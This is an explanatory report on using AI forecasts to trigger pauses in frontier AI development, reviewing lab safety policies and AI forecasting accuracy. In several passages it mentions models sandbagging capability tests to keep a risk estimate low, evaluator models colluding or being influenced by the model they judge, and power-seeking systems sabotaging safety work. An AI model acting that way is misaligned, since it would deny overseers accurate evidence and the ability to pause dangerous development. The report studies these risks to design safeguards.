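# Using AI Forecasts to Trigger Pauses in AI Development

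## What it would mean for AI forecasts to trigger a lab's own pause

A forecast-triggered pause is a proposed safety rule for companies that build advanced AI. Under this rule, a company uses AI systems to estimate how likely its next model is to be dangerous. If the estimate passes a level set in advance, the company temporarily stops some or all of a model's training, testing, internal use or release. Since late 2023, the leading AI companies, or labs, have published policies that call for stronger safeguards once their models reach certain abilities, and AI systems have meanwhile become capable forecasters. Interest in ways to slow AI development has also grown. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to control the pace of development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum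 grows for safety slowdown*. Fortune (2026) quoted the letter as saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (the frontier being the most capable models), and a forecast-triggered pause would be one such tool.

Suppose a lab is in the fifth week of a twelve-week training run. Before the run began, its board agreed to stop training if the estimated chance that the finished model could do AI research without human help rose above 20%. A forecasting system built on the lab's previous model updates this estimate every night from the latest test scores, the training logs and the researchers' notes. The estimate stays around 12% for a month, then rises to 27% overnight. The half-trained model cannot yet do such research and still fails most of the tests, but training is due to stop in the morning. The lab has already paid for seven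 more weeks of computing time, and its managers believe a rival is close behind.

### From capability tests to forecasts

The board's rule is a variant of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop these commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, called the tripwire or trigger, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs the time. In his example, a model could talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot do this should not keep the model.

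Labs run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do now, to find out whether it has reached a tripwire. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives an example in which the ideal test would give amateurs basic equipment and the model, and see whether they produce a weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so the usual substitute is a set of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easy quiz probably can't stand in for an expert, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. If a model does well on those, he argues, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability.

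Even a hard test can only describe a model that already exists, so by the time the result is positive, the lab already has the dangerous model. Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, in which the lab introduces safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near. A forecast puts a number on this buffer by stating a probability or date for something that has not yet happened. It is useful because it provides lead time, the interval between the warning and the danger.

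Forecasts of this kind already exist in simple forms. In METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models, the lab would fit curves relating training compute to test scores to predict how much compute a model would need to cross a threshold. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a chance of about 31% that Google DeepMind will report crossing its own threshold for automated machine-learning research before the end of 2027. A crossing that the company did not announce would not count.

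Another source of evidence is monitoring, which means watching what a model does while it trains or works. Monitoring can catch a model breaking into a computer it was told to leave alone, but it provides little evidence about what next month's model will do.

### The loop in five steps

The hypothetical lab takes measurements, makes a forecast, compares it with the trigger, pauses development, and later decides whether to resume. An AI system could replace a person at any of these steps, and the consequences would depend heavily on which one.

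Measurement already relies on AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's actions and available reasoning. The company estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. AI systems can also write test questions, run the tests and sort the results, which would otherwise take staff time.

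The forecasting step turns this evidence into a probability, and for that someone has to frame a question with a definite answer. The closest existing design comes from the economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. He wants each question to be as exact as a contract on a prediction market. One of his examples supposes that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards, and asks for the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model a substantial cause. This is a conditional forecast: it concerns what will happen if the developer takes a given decision. For the imagined lab the quantity is

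p = P(the finished model can do AI research unaided | training continues as planned).

The lab then compares the forecast with the threshold. The rule is "halt if p > t", with t at 0.20, so a forecast of 0.27 triggers a halt. A lab that tracks several dangers also needs a rule for combining their forecasts, and Abaluck suggests that it might use the highest. Software can do all of this. A person adds discretion, including the option to override the trigger and continue development. An override can spare a lab from pausing over a mistaken alarm, but it is also the obvious way for a lab to ignore a justified one.

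Either people or an automated system must carry out a pause. OpenAI's procedure of August 2026 leaves the decision to people but reverses the usual burden of proof. The most serious alarms page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In November the company began stopping research jobs automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Both arrangements respond to what a model has just done. Stopping a run because of what a later version might do is harder for the people in charge, because they have no incident to point to.

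Deciding when to resume is harder. Waiting does not make the finished model less capable, so if the lab restarted the same run a month later, p would still be about 27%. If "halt if p > t" were its only rule, the lab would have to either stay stopped for good or abandon the rule. It also needs to forecast the probability of serious harm if work resumes with new safeguards in place. Abaluck's proposal takes this approach. His forecasts concern disasters, and activity resumes after a human audit, once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

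Labs have less guidance for this step than for the others. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes a literature search that found many numerical thresholds for when a developer must act but none for what counts as an adequate safeguard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though the company calls that standard aspirational for now. An AI system could draft such a case or look for flaws in it.

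### What a lab can stop

"Pause" on its own is too vague to act on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a lab can stop work at any of these stages while the others continue. If the imagined lab stops training, its existing models stay in use. If it blocks only the release of a finished model, it protects the public from misuse, but its own researchers can still use the model to develop its successor, which is the danger the board's trigger was meant to address.

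A lab can also pause only part of its work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks even this short wait would help prevent a runaway loop in which each model improves the next without review. During its summer pause, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run but went ahead with smaller ones. A trigger therefore has to specify which activity it stops, and a forecast about one activity may not apply to another.

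### Two meanings of "reflexive"

People who call such a loop reflexive may mean one of two things. The first is that AI is judging AI. In the imagined lab, the forecaster is derived from the previous model, the monitors may be too, and they are all judging the next model. Systems with common training may share blind spots, and a capable model might try to influence its judges. To guard against collusion, Abaluck wants to use several evaluator models of different origins without telling the labs which ones are in use.

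The other meaning concerns the forecast's effect on events. If an estimate of 27% stops the run, the model never reaches the threshold and the forecast looks like a false alarm. Such a forecast is self-defeating, because it becomes false when people act on it. This is partly a success, since Abaluck writes that the rule is working if labs respond by behaving more carefully. But the lab then has no result against which to score the forecaster, and everyone whose work depends on the run has a reason to care what the estimate is.

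Either difficulty can occur without the other. A panel of human experts whose estimate could stop a training run would face the second difficulty but not the first. FutureSearch's estimate about Google DeepMind has little effect on events as long as nobody at the company acts on it, so it largely avoids the second. A pause triggered by the forecasts of a lab's own models would face both.

### The case for using AI in the decision

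The broadest argument for accepting these complications comes from *AI for AI safety*, a 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic. He describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up work on making AI more capable. In the other, AI that people can use safely improves their ability to make systems safe, evaluate risk, and hold back when they need to. If the first loop runs on machine labour while risk evaluation still moves at human speed, evaluation falls behind. Carlsmith singles out forecasting as a promising use because forecasts can be scored against what happens, which gives a quantitative signal for training and checking the forecaster. Better forecasts could also promote what he calls individual caution, since an actor who sees the consequences of a step more clearly may decide not to take it.

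The most straightforward advantage of AI forecasts is speed. The imagined lab gets a new estimate every night, whereas a panel of experts might need weeks, a large part of a twelve-week run. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says more generally that progress may become too fast for people to follow without automated help.

How much the evaluators can read may matter more. Abaluck would give his AI evaluators read-only access to code, training runs and research notes at every frontier lab. No human team could read all of that, and few labs would let outsiders try. The AI evaluators would run in sealed environments and release only probabilities and a confidential record for regulators, so labs could give them access without revealing secrets to competitors.

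Consistency is a more modest benefit. A review committee's judgement may shift with who attends and how close the launch is. A fixed system can answer the same question every night from the same kinds of evidence, and the lab can rerun it on old evidence to see what changed the forecast. However, the system can also make the same errors consistently. Forethought concedes that current language models have uneven calibration (their 70% forecasts do not reliably come true 70% of the time) and often fail to recognise when a question is unlike those they have handled before, as many of the most important questions are.

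The online essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists triggers for a pause that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or one that breaks out of containment in a toy experiment. Models have since done such things, but development continued, and nobody had to explain why because there was no written rule. A lab would find it much harder to dismiss a dated forecast of 27% when its own dated limit was 20%, provided that someone outside the lab can see both.

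These advantages depend on timing. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal but still unable to overpower people, though he doubts that it will last long, if it exists at all. He also worries that power-seeking systems would sabotage safety work in particular, and that people would not be able to tell good safety work from bad. A commenter on the essay asked who evaluates the risk, how the evaluation reaches the people who decide, and why they would act on it. A lab has to answer these questions to have a working trigger, but Carlsmith replied that his framework deliberately leaves them open.

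### The argument as six premises

The case for a forecast-triggered pause holds only if all of the following are true.

1. AI can forecast the danger early and accurately enough. In the example, an alarm with seven weeks to go leaves time to act. The same alarm on the last day leaves almost none.
2. The forecast stays informative once a pause depends on it.
3. The AI systems that supply the evidence report it truthfully. A model that deliberately did badly on its tests, a practice known as sandbagging, could have kept the estimate at 12%.
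4. The company does not bend the reading. Its managers choose the questions, the tests, the forecasting system and the limit, and each choice can move the result without anyone telling a lie.
5. People obey the alarm, and the halt works.
6. Outsiders have reason to believe all this in advance.

The six premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 53%. In practice they are not independent, because a company willing to skew a forecast would probably override an alarm as well.

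A lab might benefit from the rule even if no outsider believed in it, since the lab could still stop in time. But outsiders' belief matters because it can affect what other developers do. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives a simple model of two competing countries in which the risk of human extinction is 50% if yours rushes ahead and builds superintelligence first, and 10% if both hold back. With those numbers, each side may prefer to go slowly if it expects the other to do the same, and to race otherwise. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points to a way to change such expectations. AI forecasters with strong track records could bring rivals' views of the future closer together if enough parties trusted them. Abaluck writes that labs could pilot a scheme like his, but that they have too little incentive to reduce existential risk.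 He would have a government agency or its contractor run the forecasters and control the trigger.

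## What lab safety policies say about when to pause

The imagined lab's board wrote down a limit of 20% and had a forecast to compare with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published rules about when they would hold back a model, but none of the rules discussed here compares a forecast with a numerical limit. Most depend on a test result or the judgement of a few executives, and forecasts are secondary. The main exception is an Anthropic threshold that is met if the company expects something to happen. Anthropic announced in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had reached this threshold.

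### Anthropic's original rule

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), published that September, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Models that could do more harm needed stricter security and safeguards. Anthropic put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

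Anthropic wrote that following this scheme of levels implied a commitment to pause scaling, or delay deploying new models, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic made no exception for competition, writing in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. It did foresee loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

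To keep this promise, Anthropic gave its test alarms the kind of buffer that Karnofsky describes, measured in effective compute. This is roughly the computing power that an equally capable model would have needed if training methods had not improved. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that set off a test and the level it was worried about.

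The sixfold buffer covers the fourfold growth in effective compute between tests. Suppose the alarm sounds at an effective compute of E, so the danger begins at 6E. In the worst case, the lab runs a test just below E and finds nothing, then runs the next test just below 4E and triggers the alarm. Effective compute can still grow by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before it reaches the danger level, so training can continue for a while as staff finish the tests. With a threefold buffer, the model could have passed the danger level between the two tests.

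However, the sixfold buffer was itself a prediction that a model which had only just set off the alarm would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

If the alarm sounded and the next level's security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the model. If the test proved too cautious, the company would write new tests, amend the policy and continue. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and executives would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

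So a measurement started the pause, and people judged what it meant. Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training it, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. That likelihood is nearly the same quantity that the imagined lab calculates every night. But the forecasts were "not hard commitments" and served only to inform executives, the board and others about the company's risks, so a high forecast would not stop anything.

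### Why the buffer disappeared

Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasted about a year. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

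The second version of the policy dropped the figure and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test results. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, which could miss new risks or give a warning too early, it required staff to make a written case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This made the rule more flexible, but an outsider would find it harder to judge a written case than to check whether a model had passed a listed test.

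Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, still had a firm rule about pausing training. The rule applied when a model needed stronger security than the company could immediately provide. Anthropic would then monitor new models during pretraining, the first main stage of training, and pause training of any that became at least as capable as that model. If the company could not show that a model was below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision. They could also approve quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance.

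Forecasts remained informal in this version. Staff had to estimate how much test results might improve before the next full round of testing, and Anthropic hoped to make these estimates reliable enough to use in judging risk.

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said this conclusion required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The rule was written as though staff could establish what a model was able to do, but applying it increasingly depended on their opinion.

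### A duty to pause that depends on competitors

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended the unilateral commitment, a decision that remains disputed. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

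In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months that explain the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, though it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone.

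Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps this structure. An appendix sets out commitments for three scenarios. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automated research.

In the scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", Anthropic has developed such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it does. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

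The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that their own risks are contained. In that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, as far as it can tell, and will delay development and deployment until it has done so.

In the remaining scenario, "General upleveling", a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

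None of these scenarios requires a delay in a close race with a careless rival, the situation the rewrite was meant to address. Under these rules, the imagined lab's managers would have to stop only if they had strong evidence that their rival, and any others close to the same point, had the danger under control. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but that is a statement of intent and depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge.

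To know whether it is in the lead, Anthropic also has to forecast whether another company will soon build a comparable model. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and any plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

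### The doubled-progress threshold

The threshold for automated research determines which models count as highly capable. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation. The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

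Doubling the rate is a stricter condition than doubling the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, and because the gains multiply, the yearly total would be 9 × 9 = 81. A year with an 18-fold gain would fall well short. If G is the gain in one year, the rate relative to normal is

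ln(G) / ln(9).

This gives 2 for an 81-fold gain but only about 1.3 for an 18-fold gain.

The word "expect" makes this trigger partly a forecast, since the company can cross the threshold before faster progress appears in any results. Even the "observe" route requires Anthropic to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and whether the trend will lead to further acceleration, and no test can supply either estimate. Under a clarification added in July, the second estimate can determine whether the threshold is crossed. If AI tools had greatly sped up research but other sources of progress had slowed, leaving the overall rate steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because there would be a good argument that progress would continue at the same rate.

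A forecast is useful here because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the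 company's research is heading.

The measurements alone had not settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. With the ninefold baseline in the policy's example, that would mean a yearly gain of about 76-fold, below the 81-fold threshold. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

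Outsiders are less able to check the November decision. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic also did not specify in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

This is the closest any of these policies comes to the imagined lab's trigger, but crossing the threshold does not by itself stop anything. Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It will also log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including concerning behaviour by AI systems. At least one outside reviewer must examine any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. A delay is required only if the evidence about competitors also fits one of the two scenarios.

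Anthropic may add to these rules. In its November 2 filing, the company wrote that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control and that it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

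Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The delay is to last six weeks, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Amodei may extend it if the company is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". (The headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, refers to training, but Eadicicco and Johnson both describe a delay to release.) Whether to extend the pause depends on the company's judgement of its own safeguards, and it has published no number for making that decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing AI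 development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical capability if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for a Critical model.

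A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement in two ways. The leading indicator is that the model works as a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks) and keeps up this pace for several months. At four weeks per generation, a lab that waited three months to confirm this pace would have built about three more generations before the rule required it to stop.

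In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have time to prepare safeguards. But in both versions, the rules for halting depend on the capability level that OpenAI assigns to a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

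OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that relaxing its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's requirements therefore apply unless a rival's conduct allows it to relax them, whereas Anthropic must delay only when it has favourable evidence about its rivals.

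### Google DeepMind's early warnings and the EU's forecasting duty

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. FutureSearch's 31% forecast uses one of these levels, the one for machine-learning research. The company runs early-warning evaluations to check whether a model is approaching a level. In the 2025 version, each evaluation has an alert threshold, which is meant to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

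Google DeepMind's alert threshold is based on the same idea as Anthropic's buffer. Setting either one implicitly requires someone to predict how much a model could improve between tests. In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further refinement.

An alert leads to a response plan, which may include a pause. In 2024, the company wrote that if safeguards were not ready, it would pause deployment or development or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests. Under the 2025 version of the policy, a model that has reached a critical level can go on general release only after one of the company's governance bodies has accepted a safety case for it.

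The clearest duty to forecast is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or combined forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainty. A lab could use AI to help produce the estimate.

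The code does not require a developer to stop when the estimated date gets close. A separate rule lets developers go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before continuing. A forecast could therefore delay development or release, but each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code sets no forecast probability at which a delay is required.

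| Policy | Trigger | Type of evidence | Who decides | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A test alarm before the next level's safeguards are ready | Measurement, with a predicted sixfold margin | Company executives | Training and deployment of the model |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A new model matches one that needs security not yet in place | Measurement | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Training of the new model |
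| Anthropic, July 2026: competitor scenarios | A highly capable model, plus a clear lead or demonstrably careful rivals | Forecast and judgement | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with board and trust approval | Development and deployment, as needed |
| Anthropic, July 2026: doubled progress | The company observes or expects double the normal rate | Measurement, forecast and judgement | Anthropic | Nothing automatically |
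| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical capability without adequate safeguards | Measurement and judgement | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Further development |
| Google DeepMind, 2024–2025 | An early-warning test reaches its alert threshold | Measurement, with a predicted margin | Internal governance bodies | Possibly deployment or development |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be | Judgement and forecast | The developer, under EU supervision | Development, release or use, until the developer has acted |

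## How well AI systems forecast AI capabilities and dangers

Before a lab uses forecasts to decide when to stop a training run, it needs evidence that the forecaster is accurate about AI and gives warnings early enough to use. AI systems now predict public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Forecasts of AI progress have a worse record, and both people and AI systems have usually underestimated how fast it would be.

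### How a forecasting system works

A forecasting system is usually a language model plus software that finds evidence for the model and combines its answers. In July 2026, the top-ranked system on ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, came from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system splits a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

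The reasoning step can be simple. In a short prompt, the forecasting platform Metaculus asks its own bots to note how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes, before giving a probability. It also advises them to put extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is good for most news questions but questionable for questions about AI.

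A model may answer the same question differently each time, so many systems query it repeatedly, or query several models, and combine the results. Suppose the imagined lab's system produces estimates of 15%, 22%, 25%, 31% and 60%. The median is 25%, and the outlying 60% has little effect on it. The last step corrects for over- or underconfidence. If events that the system rated at 25% in the past happened 27% of the time, it reports 27% instead.

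The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (p − o)².

If the lab finishes the run and the model can do AI research unaided, the 27% forecast scores (0.27 − 1)² = 0.53. If the model cannot, the forecast scores 0.27² = 0.07. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events that even a perfect forecaster gives a 27% chance should happen about a quarter of the time. Forecasters should therefore be judged by their average score over many questions.

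### Results on public events

Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters in a tournament series called FutureEval. Typical questions from spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, pools their forecasts, and scores the result against the pooled forecasts of ten professionals. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers.

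| Season | Bot team's score against professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that the summer gap of 0.26 points was far too small to show that the professionals were really better (p = 0.935). The samples are small, so this does not prove that the teams were equal either. On the 99 questions the two teams shared in spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is far from the 20-point deficit of a year earlier.

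The best individual people still did better than the best individual bots. Professionals took the top four places in summer, down from the top nine in spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A lab would therefore do better to choose a few strong forecasters than to average many weak ones.

People and AI systems compete on one leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup. On August 20, AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. According to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026), AI systems finished first and second when the contest ended in September, and no AI had won it before.

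ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better) and the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier analyses. By July 2026, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and Cassi's ranked slightly above them on the market questions.

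Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much this comparison shows, because the human forecasts date from July 2024 and the superforecasters worked largely alone, though they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own comparison grows less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

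A second objection, which matters more for a lab, is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on market questions, and that price is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a system could score 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point index just by repeating the price. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. But of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the leading systems' extra tools, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, compared with 50 for answering 50% every time.

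The imagined lab's forecaster would have no market price to draw on when predicting whether the half-trained model will be able to do research. The FutureEval results suggest that strong systems can forecast public events without such help, since Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts. But these systems can still search the news for expert opinion, and the news doesn't cover a lab's unpublished training run.

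### The record on AI progress

Questions about AI have been unusually hard for good forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

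Todd's own forecast of AI progress was far too low. In August 2025, he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

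AI forecasters made similar mistakes. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. He calls AI a forecasting anomaly, a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, though he adds that some experts doubt there is a problem. A 5% event does sometimes happen, but a long run of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to bad luck.

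Underestimating AI progress is the dangerous error for a pause trigger. The imagined lab's estimate would stay at 12% when it should already have passed 20%, and training would continue.

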